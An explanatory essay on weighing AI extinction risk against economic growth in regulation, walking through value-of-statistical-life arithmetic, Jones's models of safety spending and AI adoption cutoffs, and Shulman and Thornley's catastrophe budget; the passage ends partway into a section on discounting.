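# Existential Risk and Economic Efficiency in AI Regulation

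## What is being weighed, and by what rules?

Governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI systems that match or outdo people at most intellectual work) can lower the chance that it causes a disaster from which humanity never recovers, but their rules can also delay the medicines, scientific results and higher incomes that people hope to get from it. Writers on the subject call the danger existential risk, and economists usually judge the sacrifice by a standard they call efficiency. Economists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about how to weigh the danger against the sacrifice, and some of the disagreement comes from loose use of the terms.

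An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown or a collapse of civilization with no recovery. In a 2022 act on disaster planning, Congress limited the term to extinction and used "global catastrophic risk" for events that would seriously set back civilization worldwide (U.S. Code, *Title 6—Domestic Security*). Economists and regulators mostly use "catastrophic risk" for the wider class of risks that could kill very many people or cause vast damage, with or without extinction. The Black Death, which killed about one in three Europeans, was catastrophic but not existential, because Europe recovered.

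Recovery makes a large difference to the economics. Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, built a lecture around it in May 2026, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He starts from a standard formula for social welfare and adds one term:

$$W = E\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,S_t\,dt$$

Here c_t is consumption at time t, u is the wellbeing people get from it, ρ is the discount rate on later wellbeing, and E is the average over possible futures. S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A depression or a war lowers c_t for a time, but extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, so the integral adds nothing from that date on. Growth raises W by increasing c_t, while a dangerous technology lowers W by making it less likely that S_t stays at 1. A single technology may well do both.

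Regulators have a fairly small set of options. Under licensing, a firm needs permission to train or sell a powerful system, which the government can withdraw. A testing rule requires developers to check a system for dangerous abilities before release and to hold it back if it fails. Limits on computing power cap the chips or the total amount of calculation that may go into one model, on the reasoning that officials can count chips more easily than ideas. A pause stops training or release above some level of capability, either for a fixed time or until developers meet a condition. Liability lets firms proceed but makes them pay afterwards for the harm they cause. Governments can also leave AI firms under the general law that applies to any other business. Another option is a tax. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, whom Gilson (2026) interviewed for the university's business school, suggests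 taxing the specialized chips that AI developers use and spending the revenue on safety research.

These instruments differ in when they impose costs and how much officials must know to use them. Liability costs harmless firms little and works well for ordinary accidents, but no company has the assets to pay for millions of deaths, and no one would survive an extinction to sue. A pause requires less knowledge of particular systems, but it delays harmless systems along with the rest. Testing is more selective, provided the tests detect the relevant dangers.

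### Efficiency and growth

Economic efficiency means getting the largest total net benefit, with each gain or loss valued at what people would pay to get or avoid it. Cost-benefit analysis applies this standard by adding up a rule's expected benefits and costs in money and comparing the totals. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a policy passes if the winners gain enough that they could, in principle, compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Nobody has to pay that compensation, so an efficient rule can leave some people poorer. The agency acknowledges that the test ignores how benefits and costs fall on different people, and that officials will typically need other information.

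A rule can raise economic efficiency while lowering output. Suppose a factory adds $5 million a year to gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year), but its smoke does $8 million of damage to the neighbors' health, for which the owner pays nothing. A rule that closes the factory lowers GDP by $5 million, but it leaves people $3 million better off in total because it also prevents the health damage, which GDP doesn't count. If the damage were only $3 million, the same rule would leave people $2 million worse off. A rule that prevents a real harm is therefore efficient only if the harm exceeds what the rule gives up.

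The same logic applies when the harm is a small chance of killing everyone rather than smoke. Leigh concedes that some regulation will slow particular lines of development, but argues that it may still raise welfare if it makes growth less hazardous. On his account, an economy that doubled both its GDP and its extinction risk would have done much worse than its national accounts suggest. Whether slowing AI is efficient depends on the sizes of the gain and the hazard, and a slowdown that does not improve safety is a loss.

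### Why markets may supply too little safety

Before recommending a rule against something dangerous, economists normally look for a reason why the people making the decision would get it wrong on their own. The usual reason is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. In its guidelines for economic analysis, EPA (2024) names externalities as the most likely motive for environmental policy. Leigh's central claim is that safety from extinction has this problem in an extreme form. He holds that the marginal social benefit of reducing the risk exceeds the marginal private benefit, so one more dollar spent on safety is worth far more to everyone together than to whoever spends it.

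He then breaks down what the effort does. The probability of extinction, here p, rises with the stock of dangerous capability, A, and falls with defensive capacity, D:

$$\frac{dp}{dM} = \frac{\partial p}{\partial A}\frac{\partial A}{\partial M} + \frac{\partial p}{\partial D}\frac{\partial D}{\partial M}$$

Both products are negative. Effort can restrain A, which for AI includes more powerful and more autonomous models and faster AI-assisted research. A pause works mostly in this way. Effort can also build up D, which includes testing, monitoring and alignment research (work on making systems pursue the aims people actually have), for example through public funding of safety research.

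Private incentives push mostly towards A. A firm keeps much of the profit from building a more capable model, but its rivals and later generations benefit from any safety technique it discovers without paying for it. Competition makes this worse. Jones told Gilson that the AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each company reasons that the others will carry on whether or not it slows down, and that it may be more careful than they are, so it stays in the race.

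Governments have a similar problem with one another, because survival is a global public good and every country benefits no matter who pays. Suppose a safety measure is worth ten times its cost to the world as a whole, with the benefit spread evenly across everyone alive. If a country with 5% of the world's people paid for it alone, its citizens would receive benefits worth only half the cost. A government that considered only its own citizens would decline and hope that somebody else paid. Voters give it little reason to do otherwise because, as Leigh observes, successful prevention means that nothing dramatic happens, which is hard to campaign on.

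People who do not exist yet cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue, and no market records what they would pay to be born into a surviving civilization. How much this matters depends on which ethical view one takes. On the total view, which counts all the wellbeing there will ever be, extinction destroys the value of every worthwhile life that would have followed. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, usually those alive now, and someone who never comes into existence has lost nothing. Leigh leans towards the total view but acknowledges that it has difficulties of its own. Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices, usually draws on similar reasoning.

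Discounting can give future lives almost no weight, even in an analysis that counts them. Economists commonly discount future income by 3 to 5% a year. Leigh points out that at 5%, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives 500 years from now; the ratio is about 39 billion to one. He thinks few people would accept that, and suggests that a discount rate suited to income is much less suited to the survival of later generations.

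The externality argument, however, applies even if only people now alive count, because companies still race and governments still free-ride. AI executives have a reason to be careful, since they would die in an extinction too. But each of them weighs their own life, and those of family and friends, against a large private gain, while the risk falls on about 8 billion people.

A better reply is that markets might supply too little AI as well as too little AI safety, because inventors rarely capture everything their inventions are worth. If an AI system helps to find a cancer drug, much of the benefit goes to patients and to other firms, and economists ordinarily treat such spillovers as grounds for subsidizing research. Leigh mainly claims that innovation tilts towards capability and away from defense, and this reply doesn't refute that. But slowing AI overall is justified only if the danger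 left out of market prices exceeds the benefit left out of them. Knowing that the social return to safety exceeds the private return doesn't settle this, because the gap could be small or large. A market failure also doesn't guarantee that officials will do better, since governments neglect the problem too by Leigh's own account.

### The price of a small risk

To get a magnitude, an economist has to put deaths and dollars on one scale. The standard device is the value of a statistical life, and EPA derives it with a simple example. Imagine 100,000 people, each of whom would pay $100 on average to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. If all of them get that reduction, the group can expect one death fewer. Together they would pay

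$$\$100 \times 100{,}000 = \$10 \text{ million}$$

and that is the value of one statistical life. Dividing the individual payment by the individual reduction in risk, $100 by 0.00001, gives the same answer. The evidence for such payments comes from surveys and from behavior, such as the extra wages that workers get for dangerous jobs or what people spend on smoke detectors and safer cars. Nobody in the example is putting a price on a particular person's certain death.

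Ten million dollars is a round and now somewhat low figure for the value of a statistical life. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. The EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts must update to the year of their analysis. Ten million is still common in work on AI, including Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), and it keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

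Two features of the derivation matter when the danger is extinction. First, the payments are for small reductions in risk. According to the EPA, its regulations typically reduce a person's risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. Multiplying $10 million by a reduction of 10 percentage points gives $1 million per person, which most people could not pay however much they wanted to. Second, the method counts expected deaths, regardless of whether people die separately or all at once. In a group of 100,000, a 1-in-100,000 chance that everybody dies together has the same expected toll as one ordinary death. Many people feel that the two are not equally bad, if only because the group itself would be gone, and much of the disagreement over extinction is about whether they are right.

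### Three ways to decide

A regulator could price the risk, calculating a rule's benefit as the fall in the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the value of what the catastrophe would destroy. The rule is worth having if this benefit exceeds its cost. It is often convenient to calculate the break-even risk reduction instead, which is the fall in probability at which the benefit equals the cost. Pricing treats the value of survival as very large but finite. It also requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and the estimates that Leigh cites for AI range from zero to well above 10%.

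People who distrust those estimates can turn to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protection against serious harm before anyone has proven the harm. A workable version sets conditions in advance, for instance that the harm would be irreversible and that there is credible evidence of how it could happen. Once a danger meets those conditions, the regulator acts without waiting for agreement on its probability. Costs may still affect which protection the regulator chooses.

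Others would give survival lexical priority, which means that no amount of economic gain can make up for any reduction in the chance of survival. Economic gain then matters only in choosing between policies that are equally good for survival.

The three approaches lead to different decisions in an extreme case, such as a rule that would cost each American $850 and lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. At $10 million a life, the reduction is worth one cent to each person, so a regulator who prices risks would reject the rule. A regulator who gives survival lexical priority would have to adopt it. A precautionary regulator would ask whether the danger meets the conditions for acting and, if it does, whether a cheaper protection would be enough.

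### The delay rule

A less extreme example, here called the delay rule, is more useful for comparing the arguments. Under this rule, the United States requires AI developers to temporarily hold back their most capable systems while making them safer. This costs the country 1% of one year's GDP, about $850 a person, and cuts the probability of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by 0.1 percentage point, or 1 in 1,000.

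Both figures are invented, because nobody has measured what such a delay would cost or how much safety it would add. The cost is at least easy to picture. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product per capita* puts output per person at $86,146 in 2024 and $90,012 in 2025, so 1% is $861 or $900, and $850 is a slightly low round figure. In the bureau's *Gross Domestic Product* series, 1% of the national total for 2025 is about $308 billion.

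The reduction is in percentage points, so it is the same size whether the probability falls from 5% to 4.9% or from 0.3% to 0.2%. It is net of side effects, such as developers moving abroad or a less careful rival catching up during the delay. Those effects could cancel the reduction or turn it into an increase. The example counts only costs to Americans, although the lower risk would benefit people everywhere.

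## How much is it worth paying to make an AI catastrophe less likely?

At $10 million a life, the delay rule passes a cost-benefit test easily. It lowers each American's chance of dying in the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point, which is worth

$$0.001 \times \$10{,}000{,}000 = \$10{,}000$$

to each of them, against a cost of $850. In a population of 340 million the rule would prevent 340,000 expected deaths, worth $3.4 trillion, for a little under $300 billion.

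Since the 0.1 point is invented, the break-even risk reduction is more informative:

$$\frac{\$850}{\$10{,}000{,}000} = 0.000085$$

That is 0.0085 percentage points, or about 1 in 12,000. The delay would still be worthwhile if it achieved a tenth of the assumed reduction, but not if it achieved only a twentieth. The case for it doesn't require a high probability of catastrophe. Jones told Gilson that even a 1% probability justifies economically large measures. But a risk can't fall below zero, so anyone who puts the entire danger below 0.0085% has to reject the rule.

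Richard Posner, a US federal judge and a leading scholar of law and economics, applied this kind of reasoning to various existential risks in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). According to Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Posner used the value of life to argue that people are willing to pay a lot to avoid them. Jones asks how much it is worth paying to reduce the risk from AI, and he begins with Covid-19.

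The US response to Covid is decent evidence that a rich country will give up several percent of its output when it takes a danger seriously, but it is poor evidence of how much to spend on AI. The United States effectively spent about 4% of GDP, in lost economic activity, on a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. At $10 million a life, removing a 0.3% risk is worth $30,000 a person, while 4% of GDP is only about $3,400 a person. However, the sacrifice didn't remove the risk, because 1.3 million Americans died anyway. Its value depends on how many deaths it prevented, which can't be determined from the mortality rate. Jones himself says that there is little sense that 4% was the optimal amount, and that the pandemic was relatively short. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should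 We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, adds that Covid deaths were clearly identifiable and the costs of the response well defined, while both are less clear for AI.

### Jones's model

For that, Jones builds a model with one representative person, who has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and mitigation, x, meaning anything that lowers the risk. The catastrophe can happen only once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline case. Its probability, δ(x), falls as spending on mitigation rises. The person chooses x to maximize

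$$u(c) + \bigl(1-\delta(x)\bigr)\,\beta V \qquad \text{where } c + x = y$$

Here V is the wellbeing the person can expect from the rest of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. More mitigation means less to enjoy now and a better chance of collecting V. The best choice is the point at which one more dollar of mitigation adds as much expected wellbeing later as it takes away today. Writing s for the share of income that goes to mitigation, Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three things:

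$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times \tilde{V}$$

The first factor, η, measures how effective spending is. It is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk itself, and the third is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. This value is about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and average consumption is $56,000 a year. Jones first uses an η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, both of which he considers low, and gets 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

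The full calibration replaces the guess about η with a formula for how spending lowers the risk. Without mitigation the risk is 1%, and half of it can't be removed at any price. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The danger comes at the end of the ten years, when a typical person now aged 40 would have 30 years left to live, so Jones lowers the value of life to $7.5 million, or roughly 120 years of consumption after discounting. He gives no weight to future generations.

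With these settings, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. It drops to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% or if a life is worth $5 million. Counting a single future generation the size of the present one raises it to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the initial risk between 0 and 2% and the other unknowns over similarly wide ranges. The average optimum was 8.1% of GDP, and about 65% of the runs gave at least 1% of GDP.

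In a third of the runs the optimum was zero. Jones derives an approximate test for when this happens:

$$\xi \times T \times \text{WTP} < 1$$

ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and WTP is what it would be worth to get rid of all the removable risk, as a multiple of a year's GDP. In the baseline these are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, and the product is 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, or if the initial risk were 0.1%, the product would fall below 1 and the person should spend nothing.

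The large percentages are hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person at today's incomes. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth $33,000, so each person would pay about four times what the added safety is worth. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units, because Jones counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the consumption lost in only one. Counting the loss in all ten years divides the product in the test by ten, from 3 to 0.3, and optimal spending in the baseline becomes zero. The simulations use the same formula, so their average is probably too high as well.

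Jones's August 2025 slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* summarize the baseline as spending a year's GDP to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. This would cost about $85,000 a person for a reduction worth $25,000. Each 1% of GDP reduces the risk by an average of 0.0025 percentage points, but would have to reduce it by 0.0085 to break even. The delay rule passes this test because it assumes a reduction of 0.1 percentage points for the same money, about 40 times the baseline average.

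Jones's simpler opening argument still holds. Completely removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 a person, so if the risk is spread over two decades, people should be willing to give up about 5% of GDP a year to eliminate it. This is an upper limit, and how far below it the right amount falls depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

The 15.8% and 8.3% figures come from the March 2025 working paper. The final version, Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), is a chapter in the University of Chicago Press volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Its abstract repeats the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios, even if no value is placed on future generations. It is slightly more cautious about timing, placing the AI risk that is at least as large as Covid's "over the next decade or two" instead of the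 next decade.

Jones has since gone on leave from Stanford to join The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. The economist Justin Wolfers, who explains Jones's framework in his newsletter Platypus Economics, notes that Jones did the work before the move.

### A budget for governments

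Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, start from a list of things that a government could buy. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider three possible sources. Their probabilities come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

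$$1 - (0.90 \times 0.97 \times 0.95) \approx 17\%$$

That is about 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. If a catastrophe would kill 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, each US citizen has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next decade, after allowing for Americans who will die of something else first. Shulman and Thornley say this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. AI accounts for more than half of the catastrophe risk, and they call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three.

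The proposed measures would cost about $320 billion over ten years, rounded up to $400 billion. More than half would go to the pandemic defenses in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, extended for another five years. A further $122 billion would pay for a network that monitors wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. Up to $10 billion would go to reducing nuclear risk, and up to another $10 billion to AI safety and governance.

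They then value a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of global catastrophe, using assumptions deliberately unfavorable to the measures. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time. They also assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets all the safety at the end of the decade, discounted at 7% a year. The reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion before discounting and $646 billion after it, well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the measures pass a cost-benefit test even if later generations are given no weight. The delay rule also still passes comfortably when its benefit is discounted over ten years at 7%, which cuts that benefit from $10,000 to about $5,100 a person and doubles the break-even risk reduction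 to 0.017 percentage points.

The weakest part of the argument is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a very large number of worlds like this one, and claim that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That is a judgment, although they think 0.5 points is closer to the truth and the measures would break even at about 0.06. They have firmer evidence for the pandemic measures, because past pandemics provide a record that has no equivalent for AI. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 occurs about once a century, one estimate of its cost to the United States is $16 trillion, and the pandemic measures would pay for themselves just by making such events a little rarer.

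It is also a spending program, and AI gets only about 3% of the money. On the same assumptions, the $10 billion for AI would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000, which seems a modest requirement. That money would pay for research and policy work, so someone could accept every number in the calculation and still oppose a rule that holds AI systems back.

Shulman and Thornley's other purpose is to persuade longtermists to argue this way. They think the usual longtermist case would justify too much sacrifice to be a good basis for public policy. If the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice by people alive today is worth making for a minuscule reduction in the risk. Governments would have to build self-sustaining underground colonies, pay researchers high salaries not to work on risky technologies, and cut Social Security and medical care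 to pay for it. They might also regulate new technology so cautiously that people missed out on cures. Shulman and Thornley note that Posner made a similar point in 2004. No democratic government could sustain such a policy, because most citizens care only to a limited extent about whether future generations exist.

A longtermist might reply that unpopularity doesn't make the argument wrong. One response is that governments would lose little by setting the argument aside, since a policy guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Most of the best measures pass a cost-benefit test anyway, and each measure adopted tends to reduce the benefit of adding others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape ends in existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. A measure that halves either probability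 removes half a percentage point of risk if adopted first, but only a quarter of a point if adopted second.

This argument is persuasive for pandemics, where many cheap measures are available, but less clearly right for AI. If research funding achieved little and only a long, very costly halt made much difference, the cheap measures would leave most of the danger in place, and the two policies would differ substantially. Shulman and Thornley do leave some room for longtermist concern. They suggest that if Americans would willingly contribute $5 a year each to protect the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors might rebuild.

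### Everyone dying at once

All of these calculations add up individual deaths. Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals, and the economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, points out that Jones has to assume it is. She doubts that societies act as if the two were the same.

Her evidence comes from US spending on defense against asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She generously puts that spending at $3 billion and guesses that it has lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. Among 340 million people, that saves about 4,000 expected lives at roughly $750,000 each. Jones uses $7.5 million per life. At her lower figure, the delay rule's 0.1-point reduction is worth only $750 a person, so the rule narrowly fails the cost-benefit test.

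But people often pay much less for a thing than it is worth to them. Wolfers gives the example of airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save some 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life. That doesn't mean Americans would refuse to pay $2 million. Asteroid defense may likewise be worth more than it costs. Chevalier can infer value from spending only by assuming constant returns, meaning that each additional billion would buy as much safety as the last. Under that assumption, stopping at $3 billion shows an unwillingness to pay more. She acknowledges that dropping it would raise her figure, though she still thinks spending is low. She suggests that this may also be because the public has trouble judging tiny probabilities and countries rely on one another to pay. In a 2023 Pew survey that she cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defense.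 The asteroid budget is therefore better evidence of what governments will do about extinction than of what avoiding it is worth.

People have no obvious reason to pay less to avoid dying if everybody else would die too. A parent who would spend $100 to reduce her own risk of death by 1 in 100,000 would presumably spend at least as much on a measure that also protected her children. A few people might care less about a death that left nobody behind to grieve or to go without support. Others think that the end of humanity is a further loss on top of the deaths. In a 2019 survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, which Shulman and Thornley discuss, 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, and the share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences. The value of a statistical life excludes this further loss, so $10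 million is too low for anyone who thinks the loss matters.

Jones's figure of $100,000 for removing a 1% risk may also seem unaffordable, since it is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones replies that people earn income every year, while the payment protects the rest of their lives, perhaps 40 years. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, people can spread the payment by giving up 5 to 10% of their income annually.

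That multiplication works for a 1% risk but not for a much larger one. For a 10% risk, it gives $1 million a person, or $50,000 a year for 20 years, when average consumption is $56,000 a year. It fails because each further dollar hurts more as people have less left to spend. For large risks, an economist has to work out what people would give up, as Jones does by making consumption fall with spending on mitigation.

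The delay rule avoids most of this difficulty. It costs $850, so nobody has to pay $10,000. Its risk reduction of 1 in 1,000 is still within the range of ordinary environmental rules, and the break-even reduction of 1 in 12,000 is close to the 1-in-10,000 changes that researchers often ask people to value. These are risk reductions of a size the method is normally used for, which would not be true of a policy that removed a 10% risk all at once.

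### What the money would buy

Effectiveness is the harder problem, as the repaired version of Jones's model suggests. Lashkari wonders what an investment in AI safety would consist of, and whether anyone can separate it from the pace of AI development. He notes that most of the proposals in a 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues on managing AI risks would also affect development. The economist Joshua Gans says in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow the improvement of AI dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable.

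Gans's first claim matters more than his second, which forecasts what people will do rather than what would be worth doing. If safety comes mainly from slowing down, its cost is whatever AI would have produced in the meantime, not the research budget. Jones leaves the choice of strategy open. His slides list slowing down while investing in safety research, and concentrating on narrow AI for uses such as medicine, as options. He thinks that spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is straightforward to justify. That is about $290 a person, so it would need to reduce the risk by about 1 in 34,000 to be worth it. Nobody has demonstrated a program that does this. But Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, and the first projects in a neglected field are usually among the most productive. The first billions could well buy far more safety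 per dollar than Jones's baseline assumes, even if the hundredth billion would not.

Delay may also cost less than it seems. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) argues that Americans should be more comfortable with the possibility of losing their bet on AI, because the money invested amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth. This helps correct the idea that the whole economy is at stake, but it leaves out the benefits AI might bring, including medical treatments. Cost-benefit analysis normally gives a death from cancer at least as much weight as a death caused by AI. If the delay held up treatments that would have lowered each person's risk of dying by 0.1 percentage point, it would lead to as many deaths as it prevented.

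## How much risk of extinction could faster growth justify?

The delay rule costs only $850 a person because it postpones a small part of what AI might produce. If AI could make everyone several times richer, giving it up altogether would cost far more, and some risk of extinction might be worth taking. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses two small models to work out how much risk. The final version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*.

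### When to switch the AI off

In the first model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as it runs, and each year of running it carries a probability δ of human extinction. After T years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount every year forever. Expected welfare is

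$$e^{-\delta T}\cdot\frac{N}{\rho}\,u\left(c_0e^{gT}\right)$$

where N is the population, ρ is the discount rate and u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from a year of consumption c.

Running the AI for one more year costs each person δ × u(c), because it adds a chance δ of losing everything. It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra dollar adds u′(c) to wellbeing, so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The factor N/ρ multiplies both the cost and the gain, so it cancels. The AI is worth running until the two are equal, which happens when

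$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing by u′(c) converts wellbeing into dollars, and dividing by c converts those dollars into years of consumption. For the average American, Jones spreads $10 million over 40 remaining years and gets $250,000 a year, about 6 times annual consumption of $40,000. This value rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose.

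How quickly it rises depends on the risk aversion coefficient, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. At γ = 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. If death counts as zero and today's average US consumption counts as 1, wellbeing at γ = 2 is ū − 1/c, where ū is a constant, and the value of a year of life is ūc − 1. Setting ū to 7 makes that value 6 today.

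Suppose the AI delivers 10% growth at an annual risk of 1%. The ratio of growth to risk is 10, so the AI should run until

$$7c - 1 = 10, \qquad c = \tfrac{11}{7} \approx 1.57$$

Consumption grows by 10% a year for about 4.5 years, rising by 57% in total, and the total risk of extinction is about 4%. Each survivor's wellbeing rises from 6 to 6.36. The gamble is barely worth taking, because after allowing for the chance that nobody survives, expected wellbeing is only about 1% higher than if the AI had never run.

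At γ = 1, with the same growth and annual risk, the value of a year of life rises so slowly that it reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. The AI therefore runs for 40 years, with a one in three chance of extinction over that period. For comparison, US GDP per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

If the annual risk is 2% instead, the ratio of growth to risk is 5. A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, so the AI should never run, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up", yet at γ = 1 the choice between them determines whether the AI should run for 40 years or not at all. The value of 6 matters nearly as much. Jones's later work on safety spending puts average consumption at $56,000, so a year of life valued at $250,000 would be worth only about 4.5 years of consumption. Running the AI at a 2% annual risk would then be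 justified, though only for about a year at γ = 2.

### The limits of infinite wealth

At γ = 2, wellbeing can approach 7 but never exceed it, and the average American is already at 6. Wellbeing is bounded in this way for any γ above 1. At γ = 1 or below, it rises without limit as consumption grows.

The consequences are clearest in the second model, where society chooses once and for all whether to adopt AI. If it declines, consumption grows at 2% a year and people die at a rate of 1% a year. If it adopts, it faces a single, immediate risk of extinction and then enjoys much faster growth. The risk cutoff is the highest probability of extinction at which adoption still raises expected welfare. Jones even considers a singularity, by which he means that consumption becomes infinite immediately. The cutoff at γ = 2 is then

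$$\frac{1}{7}\times\frac{1}{2} \approx 7.1\%$$

The first factor is the share of the maximum wellbeing that people don't yet have. The second is 1/2, because ordinary growth would gradually deliver that share anyway, which halves what the singularity adds at the model's discount rate. At γ = 3, the two factors are 1/13 and 1/3, and multiplying them gives a cutoff of 2.6%.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
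|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the cutoff by only about two percentage points. At γ = 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large economic literature uses values above 1. But the fact that he dislikes the conclusion is not evidence about how much people would value enormous wealth.

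The economist Philip Trammell objects that the ceiling may not be fixed, because new products may raise the most wellbeing that money can buy. Unlimited money a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics or a telephone. Tom Houlden (2024) relays this objection in *'The AI Dilemma'*, a post that summarizes and extends Jones's work. If AI raised the ceiling from 7 to 8 and ordinary growth did not, the singularity cutoff at γ = 2 would rise from 7% to about 19%.

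A risk below the cutoff is still worth reducing, because the cutoff only determines whether AI at a given level of risk is better than no AI. On these numbers, a society might be right to adopt AI at a 3% risk, but it would still be better off lowering the risk to 2.9% if doing so required a small enough sacrifice.

### Longer lives

The cutoffs at γ = 2 and γ = 3 are largest when AI also improves medicine. If a successful AI halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the cutoff at γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. Jones says that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extra consumption adds less wellbeing as people get richer, whereas an extra year of life adds a full year of wellbeing.

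Discounting explains the size of the effect. With a death rate of 1% and a further 1% discount for impatience, a person's expected remaining years are worth 1/0.02 = 50 undiscounted years. Halving the death rate makes them worth 1/0.015, or about 67. A person would accept up to a 25% chance of losing everything to get from 50 to 67, because 75% of 67 is about 50. Faster growth contributes little, since halving mortality while growth stays at 2% already gives a cutoff of about 26%.

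The argument doesn't depend on counting people who would not otherwise exist, so someone with a person-affecting view could accept it. Houlden again gets a cutoff of 25% in a version where people discount their own lives at 1% a year and AI doubles life expectancy.

The assumption about mortality is much stronger than it looks, though. In Jones's model everyone has a 1% chance of dying each year, regardless of age, so halving it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Real death rates roughly double with every eight years of adult age, so halving them at every age would add only about eight years to a typical life. A much larger extension would require slowing aging itself. For a person with 40 years left who discounts at 1%, eight more years would justify an extinction risk of roughly 13%, which is about half of Jones's figure but still well above what growth alone justifies at γ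 = 2.

As in his work on safety spending, Jones treats extinction as no worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. He acknowledges that many people disagree, and their view would lower all the cutoffs. He also omits the possibility that society might get the same treatments a little later from a safer AI. Refusing now would then postpone the longer lives instead of losing them.

### Discounting

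In the first model, the discount rate doesn't affect the cutoff, because the growth and the danger arrive at the same time. In the second, the discount rate can raise or lower the cutoff.

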